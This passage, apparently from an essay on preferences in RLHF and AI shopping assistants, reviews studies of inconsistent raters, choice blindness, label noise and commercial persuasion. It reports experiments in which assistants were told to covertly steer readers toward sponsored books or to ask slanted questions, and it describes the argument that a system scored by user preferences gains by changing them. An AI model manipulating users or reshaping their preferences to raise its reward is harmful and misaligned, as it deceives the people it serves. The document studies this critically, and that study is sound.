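These rates don't measure how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and people may have had good reason to give the two answers different scores in the other pairs. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check in the same article, which used the same similarity threshold and covered 43,933 pairs, the rate was 54.9 per cent.

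The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, four of which differ in substance. In one of these four, the first request is about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about what personal details it records. People rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which seems reasonable, but a gap of that size counts as inconsistent.

The other three pairs each contain the same request in different words, so they are a better test. People's two scores were within 15 points in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 per cent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49, so neither wording made the group stricter overall. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, and one person gave scores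 of 100 and 0. This shift in one direction fits the view that people construct their preferences when they see the options, although some people may not have recognised two technical descriptions as the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model. In the most striking example, one person scored a model's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four types:

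| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

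The researchers judged from the content of each exchange whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it, and this judgement largely determined which type they assigned. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes on this basis. Nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. The researchers also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't tell from the percentages how common each type is among ratings in general.

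### Having no attitude at all

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation with their answers months later, as if many had answered at random. People may give such answers to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

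A constructed preference is different because it draws on things the person cares about. A tenant choosing between a short commute and a low rent cares about both. If the agent asks whether they would rather live at number 14 or number 16, they can answer but may not care at all. Printing the rent in larger type should push answers about commute and rent in one direction, but answers about the house number may vary without a consistent direction. None of the four readings quite fits the answer about the house number, because the tenant has no preference before or after giving it.

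The reply to "Hello" may not be a good example of a non-attitude. The rater could have found it adequate every time without knowing what score an adequate greeting deserves, and might have preferred it to a rude reply on all three occasions. If so, the rater could rank replies consistently but had no fixed scale for scoring them, like the students in Ariely's experiments who could rank an annoying noise but had no firm price for it. Asking the rater to compare the greeting with better and worse ones would help to distinguish this from a non-attitude.

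### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict on which requests are harmful. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so they used a different measure. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random samples of that person's scores

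They then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. According to the article, removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

That percentage is difficult to reconstruct. In the simulation behind it, groups of five raters voted on whether each request was harmful, with a score of 50 as the cutoff. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen is 11 per cent of the 150 requests, so the published figure seems to be based on either a smaller set of requests or the sum of the two counts.

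More seriously, the measure doesn't show that any rater contradicted themselves. Requests on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who judges each on its merits may give a wide range of scores, while one who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm will look consistent. The stricter verdicts therefore aren't necessarily better. Verdicts in this dataset are also easy to reverse, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

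### Asking the same person again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed answers from 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

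On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. Someone tossing a coin would do so much more often, so most people seem to have based their answers on something stable. They changed their answers least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The partial reading predicts this, but so does the Bradley-Terry formula, because random slips change more answers when two scores are close.

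Another result is harder to explain by constant noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features. Their choices alone don't show whether they had thought about the problem and decided that the other features shouldn't matter, in which case their later answers deserve more weight, or were tired of the task, in which case their earlier answers do.

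There is less evidence of this kind for AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

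### Choices swapped without the rater noticing

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for it in the kind of task that RLHF raters do.

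Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they saw a new page with one answer presented as their choice and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per participant, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

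The participants' written reasons show a more mixed picture than the 91 per cent of swaps that went unnoticed:

| Written reason | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but about a third of the reasons matched the original choice even though the participant was looking at the other answer. Some of what had led to the choice apparently still influenced the participants' reasons after the swap. Other reasons fitted the swapped answer, which shows that people can defend an option they have just rejected. A rater's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why they made a choice.

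An unnoticed swap is weak evidence of whether the person had a preference when choosing, because the swap came afterwards and the page displayed only one answer. Someone might clearly prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and then forget which was which, or notice something odd and assume that the website was right. The result also doesn't mean that 91 per cent of the labels in training data are wrong, since ordinary rating websites record choices without swapping them.

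Wu could have tested whether the swap changed participants' preferences by showing them the same pairs again and seeing whether they returned to their first choice or picked the answer they had just defended. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping people's choices of faces influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. These studies are better evidence that preferences are constructed than participants' failure to notice the swap.

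Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 older models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this, apparently because they could reread the conversation. Some models needed the reasons they had written earlier to reject the false claim. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only a choice, it accepted the claim in 52 per cent of cases, up from 1.5 per cent. When the user instead reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

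### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 comparisons after reversing between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels at random. Some arithmetic helps to explain the results. If a share P of raters prefer answer a, and someone reverses a share s of all labels at random, the share of labels that favour a becomes

(1 − 2s)P + s

With P at 90 per cent and s at 20 per cent, 74 per cent of the labels still favour a, the better answer, but its lead in the Bradley-Terry formula drops from 2.2 to 1.0. Answer a stays ahead as long as s is below 50 per cent.

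The trained models showed the same pattern. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, the smaller of two reward models picked the preferred answer in new pairs only 4.5 percentage points less often. But reversing 16 per cent halved the preferred answer's average lead in score. For the larger model, this took 33 per cent. A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the preferred answer could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Wu also had the corrupted reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. A model trained on the original labels scored their choices lower as the corruption increased, but the corrupted models' scores for their own choices kept rising as they had more answers to choose from.

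Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest leads almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest leads left it mostly intact. Wu considers this worrying because unstable judgements are most likely in close cases. But a rater who guesses in close cases will agree with the original label about half the time, whereas Wu reversed all of those labels. The test therefore better represents raters who share a bias in close cases than raters who can't decide.

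### Changing people's answers to fit the formula

If people's answers don't fit the formula, developers can choose another formula or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants first learned that a vehicle on a grid lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. They then watched the vehicle and compared short stretches of two routes.

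Two natural ways to judge part of a route are to add up the points and to judge the quality of the decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one clip it makes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. In the other it makes three moves away from the goal, picks up a coin and scores −2. A person who adds up the points prefers the second clip. A person who judges the decisions prefers the first, because the vehicle can then finish with 44 points in total, compared with 39 after the second. An algorithm built on the assumption that people add up points will learn the wrong values if they are judging decisions instead.

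The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other and compared them with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards adding up points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each clip | 39–43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Trained people to use the rule | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Trained people, then changed the game | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
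| Reworded the question | 9 | Smaller effect | Not significant |

The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In most experiments, an algorithm that assumed the matching rule also learned better values from the adjusted answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express preferences without changing the underlying values. They can make that claim about this game because they had taught everyone the points and could check whether the algorithm recovered them. The reworded questions also ask different things, so different answers don't violate procedure invariance. For example, a tenant could say without contradiction that one flat has the lower rent and that the other is the better decision.

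Raters of AI answers have no table of points that fixes how much each quality is worth. Suppose a company trains them to give accuracy twice as much weight as warmth. Their choices will become more consistent, and the reward model will recover a weight of two to one. But the company chose that weight, and the choices would be just as consistent if it had chosen three to one. A reward model that fits the ratings well therefore can't show whether the procedure measured a trade-off preference or created one. Researchers could test this by training separate groups to use different weights and asking them weeks later to choose as they liked. If the groups then chose alike, the training had only taught them how to answer, but if each group kept its own weight, the training had probably changed what they preferred.

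### Better noise models, more raters and easier cases

Developers could reply that statistics can deal with unreliable ratings. They could extend the Bradley-Terry formula by replacing the difference in scores with

k × (R(a) − R(b)) + c

Here k is smaller for raters or topics with less reliable answers, and c is how strongly an irrelevant cue, such as which answer is on the left, affects the choice. If k is zero, a rater's choices carry no information about the scores. Developers could estimate k by repeating some questions and c by randomly varying the cue. They wouldn't need to know whether someone who rates greetings erratically lacks an attitude or just doesn't know how to use the scale.

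Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available but argue that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement errors need different treatment. This objection is strongest for constructed preferences. Subtracting the effect of an answer's position on the screen leaves useful information. But the same person may find the neutral reply about Kanye West admirably balanced one day and evasive another. If the wording draws attention to balance or candour, a developer can measure the wording's effect but can't subtract it to find the rater's real view, because the rater cares about both and may have no fixed weight for either.

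Averaging over many raters removes random errors but leaves any bias they share. Suppose answer a leads by 0.2, so that 55 per cent of raters would choose it. If a more confident tone adds 0.5 to answer b, only 43 per cent would choose a. With ten raters, the majority might still favour a by luck, but with ten thousand it would almost certainly favour b. More raters would therefore help with the pair of requests about the app, where the wording didn't shift the average, but not with the pair about the reactor.

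The most persuasive reply is that many judgements are easy. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people were unanimous or nearly unanimous on most comparisons of how well captions matched images, partly because many pairs differed greatly in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that stable preferences probably support such judgements. RLHF can teach a model to prefer a correct, relevant answer to a garbled one even if raters have no exact trade-off preferences.

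However, easy comparisons reveal little about trade-offs. Suppose raters value an answer as accuracy + w × warmth, with each quality scored from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

Anyone who values both qualities will always choose A over C, whatever their w. The choice between A and B depends on w, because B is better only if w is above 0.5. Raters who are sure only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.8 will therefore waver between A and B. Discarding close cases makes the data more reliable but removes much of the evidence about w. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes this kind of filter. People had been so inconsistent about answers they called slightly better that the researchers trained and tested their model only on clear preferences, which made up 291 of the 821 judgements they had kept.

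Developers could instead look for the choices on which raters change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 per cent of the items twice, preferably in different sessions, and estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. For important datasets, they would also reword some items. If raters chose A over C every time but switched between A and B, the developer could train on the first result and treat w as undetermined between 0.3 and 0.8. The language model will still strike some balance between accuracy and warmth in every answer it writes. The ratings don't determine that balance within this range, so the developer would have to choose it or let users set it.

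## Shopping assistants that select, promote and ask

A shopping assistant picks a few products out of thousands, describes them, and may ask a question or two before recommending anything. ParetoChat does similar work for delivery managers, but there is no reason for it to favour one plan over another. A shop can earn more from some products than from others, and technology companies have begun to put sponsored content into their AI tools. If shoppers arrive with settled trade-off preferences, promotion can mislead them about a product but shouldn't change how much of one quality they would give up for another. If their preferences are only partial, the assistant may determine the rest.

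### An experiment with real books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book. For logistical reasons they got its price in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment. Each time the catalogue returned results, software randomly marked a fifth of them as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or its match to the request. Someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

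One of the five groups used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top. The other four talked to an assistant that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In the placement group, the sponsored book came first, but every book had its catalogue description. In the persuasion group, the assistant wrote the descriptions and had instructions to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored book without revealing the sponsorship. Another group faced the same persuasion but read a warning that the assistant would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In the last group, the assistant had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

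After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar.

| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Reported bias | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the explanation |
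|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Placement alone had little effect. Chance could explain the search group's 22.4 per cent, and the difference between the two placement groups wasn't statistically significant. This is partly because placement only moved a book to the front of a page or set of five where it would have appeared anyway. People could easily look through five books, and the first had no more flattering a description than the fifth, so its position gave them no reason to want it. Paid placement could have a much larger effect if it brought a book onto the list from far down the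 ranking, because people can't pick a book they never see, but the experiment didn't test this.

The assistant's words had a far larger effect. Persuasion raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with placement in the same kind of chat, so at least a third of the persuasion group picked one because of what the assistant wrote. The five models didn't differ significantly.

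Salvi and colleagues also classified how the assistants described the books. In the persuasion group, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They tied sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often, and made claims about a book's reception that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue 43 points more often. Plainly false claims were rare. The assistants added caveats or warnings to the alternatives 55 points more often than to sponsored books, and gave the alternatives flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. People were most likely to pick the sponsored book when the assistant had discouraged or neglected the others. This link may not be causal, because the assistants adapted their tactics to each conversation.

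### Labels and detection

The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so labels may have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The label and concealment groups also took part about two weeks after the other three, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even so, more than half of the people who had read the warning picked a promoted book.

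Few people reported any bias. When people in the persuasion group did, about 80 per cent of the books they named as favoured were sponsored. If everyone who reported no bias is scored as zero, average accuracy was 17.9 per cent with persuasion, 35.1 per cent with labels and 9.5 per cent with concealment. Concealment made the persuasion harder to spot but also weaker, because the assistants described the sponsored books less flatteringly and the others more fully.

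Sixty per cent of the people who were shown labels still reported no bias in the recommendations. They may have noticed the labels, since someone can see that a book is sponsored and still think the advice was fair.

### What keeping the book proves

About as many people kept their book after persuasion as after an ordinary search. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants "generated genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in to pressure should have readily taken the cash. They also found no significant differences in how well people thought the book suited them or how likely they were to read it within a month.

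This evidence is weaker than it looks. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60 per cent of the persuasion group gave theirs up for a dollar. Some may have preferred money to a book that would take up to a month to arrive, but even that doesn't suggest much conviction in their choice.

The offer also compared the book with cash, not with the books the person had passed over. Suppose a reader with accurate descriptions of two novels would value one at $3 and the other at $2, but an assistant steers the reader to the $2 novel. The reader would turn down an offer of $1 for it, so the offer would not reveal the $1 loss from missing the other novel. Such losses may often have been small here, because the sponsored book was chosen at random from the five closest matches to the request. Someone who asked for fiction about the Second World War, for example, got it whether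 or not the book was sponsored.

The fall of about 5 points after the explanation is measured across everyone in the group, including the majority who had already taken the dollar. Among the 152 people in the persuasion group who had kept their book, learning how the assistant had worked led 26 (17 per cent) to give it up, while five people switched the other way. In the search group, 10 of the 133 who had kept their book gave it up.

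Those who gave up their books may have concluded that they had chosen badly, or they may have resented the manipulation. The group with labels already knew which books were sponsored and still fell by 5.0 points. These people mainly learned that the researchers had been studying manipulation, so resentment probably explains part of the change.

### Misled or newly convinced

Whether the other five in six were misled depends partly on what they believed. Suppose the assistant told a reader that critics consider a novel a landmark, and the reader chose it for that reason. If the assistant invented the claim, it misled the reader, even if the reader's preference for acclaimed novels was long settled. But if the assistant correctly pointed out that the novel resembled one the reader had loved, the reader had a good reason to choose it, even though the assistant left out similar reasons for choosing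 the other four.

The retrieved reading can explain why people got the kind of book they had asked for, but not why they picked that particular book, because a random draw decided which one the assistant praised. The discovered reading does a little better, since a lively description might bring out a liking that the reader already had, much as one night on a pillow did for Simonson. But the reader didn't get lively descriptions of the other books, which might have brought out other likings.

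The partial reading fits best. Readers seem to have had firm views about genre and subject but few about which of five suitable books to take, and what the assistant said determined that choice. If so, a reader can end up with a real preference for a book as the result of a random draw. Some readers were probably misled, since the assistants made so many claims that nobody could check. The experiment can't distinguish them from readers who formed a real preference, because it ended before anyone had read a book.

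### Influence through the question

An assistant can also influence a choice before it mentions any product. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who asks for a restaurant and is first asked whether they want meat or fish, whether they prefer somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. The user still makes the final decision, but the assistant has decided which questions to ask and in what order. Banchio and his colleagues argue that an assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes steers best by randomizing that order, since any fixed order will fail with some people.

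*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) isolates the effect of the question by keeping everything else honest. Two pairs of headphones have scores out of 10 on three qualities. Their battery life is the same, so they differ only in the other two qualities and in price.

| | Other quality | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
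| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Each user has three weights that add up to 1, and the value of a product to that user is

value = Σ weight × score / 10 − (price − lowest price) / 400

One user gives comfort a weight of 0.22, battery life 0.10 and the other quality 0.68, which makes A worth 0.760 and B 0.525. A second user gives comfort 0.68, battery life 0.10 and the other quality 0.22, which makes A worth 0.530 and B 0.801.

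The assistant asks which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life. Both users truthfully answer comfort, because their weights on it, 0.22 and 0.68, are both higher than the 0.10 they place on battery life. A separate program, which isn't told who the sponsor is, treats this as evidence that comfort matters and recommends B to both. B is the right choice for one user but leaves the other 0.235 worse off. Every step in the conversation was honest, and anyone reading it would see that the recommendation followed from the answer. A question comparing comfort with the other quality would have told the two users apart.

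Li then ran 40 simulated cases with chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. A language model wrote the question under one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild commercial instruction added that the platform would benefit if the user chose a certain product, but that the model should remain helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's best quality and leave out the rival product's best quality.

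| Instruction | Sponsored product recommended | Questions and results |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 of 40 | The basis for comparison |
| Mild commercial | 16 of 40 | Covered both important qualities in 39 cases; no recommendation changed |
| Targeted | 28 of 40 | 12 users worse off, none better off |

The mild instruction had no effect, so the experiment gives no evidence that a commercial interest alone leads a model to ask slanted questions. It shows only that slanted questions work when a model is told to ask them. They misdirected a simple statistical program just as often when it replaced the language model as recommender, so the errors came from the questions rather than from the reasoning that followed.

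The evidence is also narrow. Li is the only author, the users and their weights are invented, and every product pair follows one template, with each item strong where the other is weak. The simulated users also have fixed weights, as ParetoChat's simulated user did. If a person's weights are still unsettled, a question about comfort might not only hide the other quality but also lead the person to give comfort more weight, so that the question partly shapes the answer.

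### A good shortlist and a worse choice

An assistant could ask the right questions, show only suitable products and still leave someone worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes how this could happen in a mathematical model of a market with a premium, a middling and a basic product. Without an assistant, shoppers see only the two products the shop stocks, the premium and the basic one. The assistant can also search elsewhere. It knows each shopper's preferences exactly and shows the two products that are best for that person, who then chooses one.

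The difficulty lies in that last comparison. In the model, whichever of price and quality differs more in proportion between the two products stands out and gets its full weight. The other gets only a fraction δ of its weight. When price stands out, a product therefore seems to be worth

δ × (value of a point of quality × quality) − price

In an example with invented figures, a shopper values each point of quality at 10, δ is one half, and the maker of the premium product cuts its price from 40 to 38 in response to a new competitor.

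| | Quality | Price | True value | Seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant: premium | 10 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| No assistant: basic | 4 | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| With assistant: premium | 10 | 38 | 62 | 12 |
| With assistant: middling | 8 | 26 | 54 | 14 |

Without the assistant, the shopper buys the premium product, which has a true value of 60. With it, the shopper switches to the middling product and gets 54, even though the premium one is still on the list and has become cheaper. The assistant ranked the products correctly, but next to the middling product, the premium one seems to cost a lot for a small gain in quality. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox". The paradox affects only some shoppers, and in this market shoppers as a group still gain from lower prices and wider choice.

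The model describes a possibility, not a finding about real shoppers. It relies on salience theory, one of whose predictions failed in Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel's experiments on preference reversals. It also assumes that the shopper truly values each point of quality at 10 and that the comparison distorts this value. If the shopper has no fixed value for quality, we can't say that buying the middling product was the mistake.

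### Advice about a decoy

The Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that studies how people make decisions, tested whether an assistant protects people from known tricks. The team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 3,793 British and American adults imagined subscribing to a magazine. They could choose the online edition for $59 or the print and online editions together for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125.

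Some people had no assistant, and others could consult one. A third group had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to send a message, but its assistant asked questions to make people reflect and was instructed not to recommend an answer. The table shows roughly how many chose the cheap online edition, based on the published regression estimates.

| | Two options | Decoy added | Change |
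|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 78% | 68% | −10 points |
| Optional assistant | 83% | 65% | −18 points |
| Required assistant | 85% | 55% | −30 points |
| Required assistant that only asked questions | 81% | 64% | −17 points |

Without an assistant, the decoy didn't raise the share choosing the full package of both editions, so the people who left the cheap option seem to have taken the decoy itself. When people were required to use the assistant, the fall in the cheap option's share was three times as large. BIT found a likely reason when it tried the assistant out. When there were only two options, the assistant could describe the $125 offer as a price anchor and steer people to the cheap one. When the decoy was added, the assistant correctly identified it and warned that it pushes people towards the full package, but then recommended the full package as the most logical choice.

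The same assistant also helped with other problems, such as roughly halving the tendency to stick with an expensive booked room when a better one was free. The answer to that problem doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, whereas the answer to the magazine problem depends on how much a person wants a printed copy, and the assistant gave advice without needing to know this. The advice doesn't seem to have changed how people chose later, since the groups didn't differ significantly when they faced a similar decoy in an offer of gym classes without any assistant.

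These figures are uncertain because dropout rates differed between the groups. Of the people who started without an assistant, 94 per cent finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to use one and 65 per cent of those whose assistant only asked questions. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, dropout could account for much of the effect or even reverse it. The choices were also hypothetical, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is no longer recent.

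An agent that chooses for the user saves them from comparing products, but its choices can also depend on the options and how the shop presents them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models chose between pairs of similar products. A slightly higher customer rating made most of them 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people, and many also favoured whichever product they saw first or last. When told that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose largely on price and did little to weigh it against other features. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that agents in a simulated market tended to accept the first offer they received, so speed gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as quality did. Even an agent that always buys the best product would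 not guarantee a better deal. In the model by Guo and colleagues, such an agent can lead firms to raise their prices, because shoppers no longer undervalue quality.

### Judging an assistant without a prior preference

If every shopper had a settled trade-off preference, we could judge an assistant by how often it found the product that best fit that preference. When the preference is partly unsettled, we need standards that don't rely on it. Several exist, but each is incomplete.

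A shop can check whether people's choices stay the same when it changes the shortlist. The e-book experiment shows how to do this on a large scale. Sponsorship was random, so if it had not affected choices, about 20 per cent of the books chosen would have been sponsored, whatever people wanted to read. The actual share was 7 percentage points higher with placement in the chat and 41 points higher with persuasion. A shop could run the same test by promoting products at random for a small share of its customers. It could also add and remove decoys, which would have exposed the assistant in the magazine problem.

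The test shouldn't require perfectly stable choices. A tenant torn between the 20-minute and the 30-minute flat may well switch when the list changes, and loses little by doing so. A switch from the 10-minute flat at 1,800 to the 60-minute flat at 900 would be more worrying. But stable choices aren't always good ones, since an assistant that promoted the same flat in every conversation would get very stable results. The test therefore has to vary both which option the assistant promotes and which others appear beside it.

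It is easier to check whether the assistant covered the main trade-offs, because this requires only the catalogue and the conversation. If two flats differ in rent and commute, the assistant should ask about or explain both. A question about commuting and parking would fail this check if all the flats had the same parking. Li had a language model examine 20 of the conversations with targeted questions. The model judged all 20 recommendations consistent with the user's answer, including five that were clearly wrong for the simulated user. It also judged that none of the 20 covered the trade-off.

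Li also measured coverage by working out how badly a recommendation could turn out, given what the user had said. The two headphone users had said only that comfort mattered more than battery life. A user who says this might care only about the other quality, in which case A would be worth 0.90 and B about 0.37. Recommending B could therefore leave the user as much as 0.53 worse off. After a neutral question, 34 of the 40 recommendations kept this possible loss within Li's limit of 0.05, compared with 16 after a targeted question. When a recommendation failed, a second, neutral question repaired nearly all the damage, but asking the neutral question first would have been simpler.

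The calculation doesn't use the user's actual weights, but it is valid only if such weights exist and the formula is right. Someone also has to decide which trade-offs are the main ones. A catalogue that doesn't record street noise can't prompt a question about it. For people with partial preferences, the most useful form of coverage may be a plain statement of what they would gain and lose by choosing each option over its nearest rival, such as "this flat is 25 minutes closer and costs 400 a month more".

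Users should also be able to see and change the filter that produced the shortlist. If a tenant says that commuting is tiring and the assistant drops every flat more than 40 minutes away, it should tell the tenant and offer to bring those flats back. This matters most when the preference is open, because the tenant may have had no limit in mind until the assistant applied one.

But control over the search is not enough. People in the e-book experiment could make new requests as often as they liked, and each new set of five contained another sponsored book with a glowing description. They would have needed a way to turn the promotion off, or to see the same books with plain descriptions. They were satisfied with the assistant, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have shown that they lacked these options. Some people will accept whatever filter they are given, because if they don't know what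 they want, they may not know what to change.

The remaining standard is whether people endorse their choice after they learn how the assistant influenced it. This standard leaves the final judgment to them and allows for a preference that is new but still worth having. The offer of a dollar was a weak version of this test. A better one would show people accurate descriptions, of equal length, of all the books they had seen, reveal which ones the assistant had promoted, and let them choose again. A comparison group would see only the plain descriptions from the start. If people who had used the persuasive assistant still picked the promoted books more often than the comparison group, the persuasion would have continued to affect their choices after it was disclosed. A month later, the researchers could ask both groups whether they had read their book and liked it.

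Endorsement can mislead in both directions. Someone may reject a book they would have enjoyed, because they dislike having been manipulated. Others may defend a choice simply because they made it, and Wu's raters sometimes defended answers they had rejected. The most serious problem is that an assistant rewarded for changing what people want would pass the endorsement test whenever it succeeded. The test with random promotion would still detect this, because people's choices would continue to depend on which items were randomly promoted, however sincerely people endorsed them.

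## Four proposals for what an AI should be aligned to

An alignment target is whatever an AI system should serve or conform to. If the target is people's preferences, and developers score the system by them, a system whose conduct changes those preferences can score well by changing them. For example, a shopping assistant that earns more when people accept its suggestions can do better by finding them better products or by changing what they want.

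*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary user called Bob. At each step, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later one at 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. The totals over ten steps then depend on which of Bob's preferences the system uses to score the outcomes.

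| Preferences that count | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | 0 | −1,000 |
| Those he has at each step | 0 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories becomes worthwhile from the third step if each step is judged by his view at the time, but after just one step if only his final view counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks resemble the middle row. They compare standard RLHF to the bottom row because raters judge an answer after reading it, which means a model can gain by persuading them.

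They also prove a more general result for a person whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the highest possible average score per step is greater after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't always help, because a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which raises the score immediately but reduces trust later.

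The numbers alone don't show that the influence is bad, because they could equally describe a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves the next nine. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

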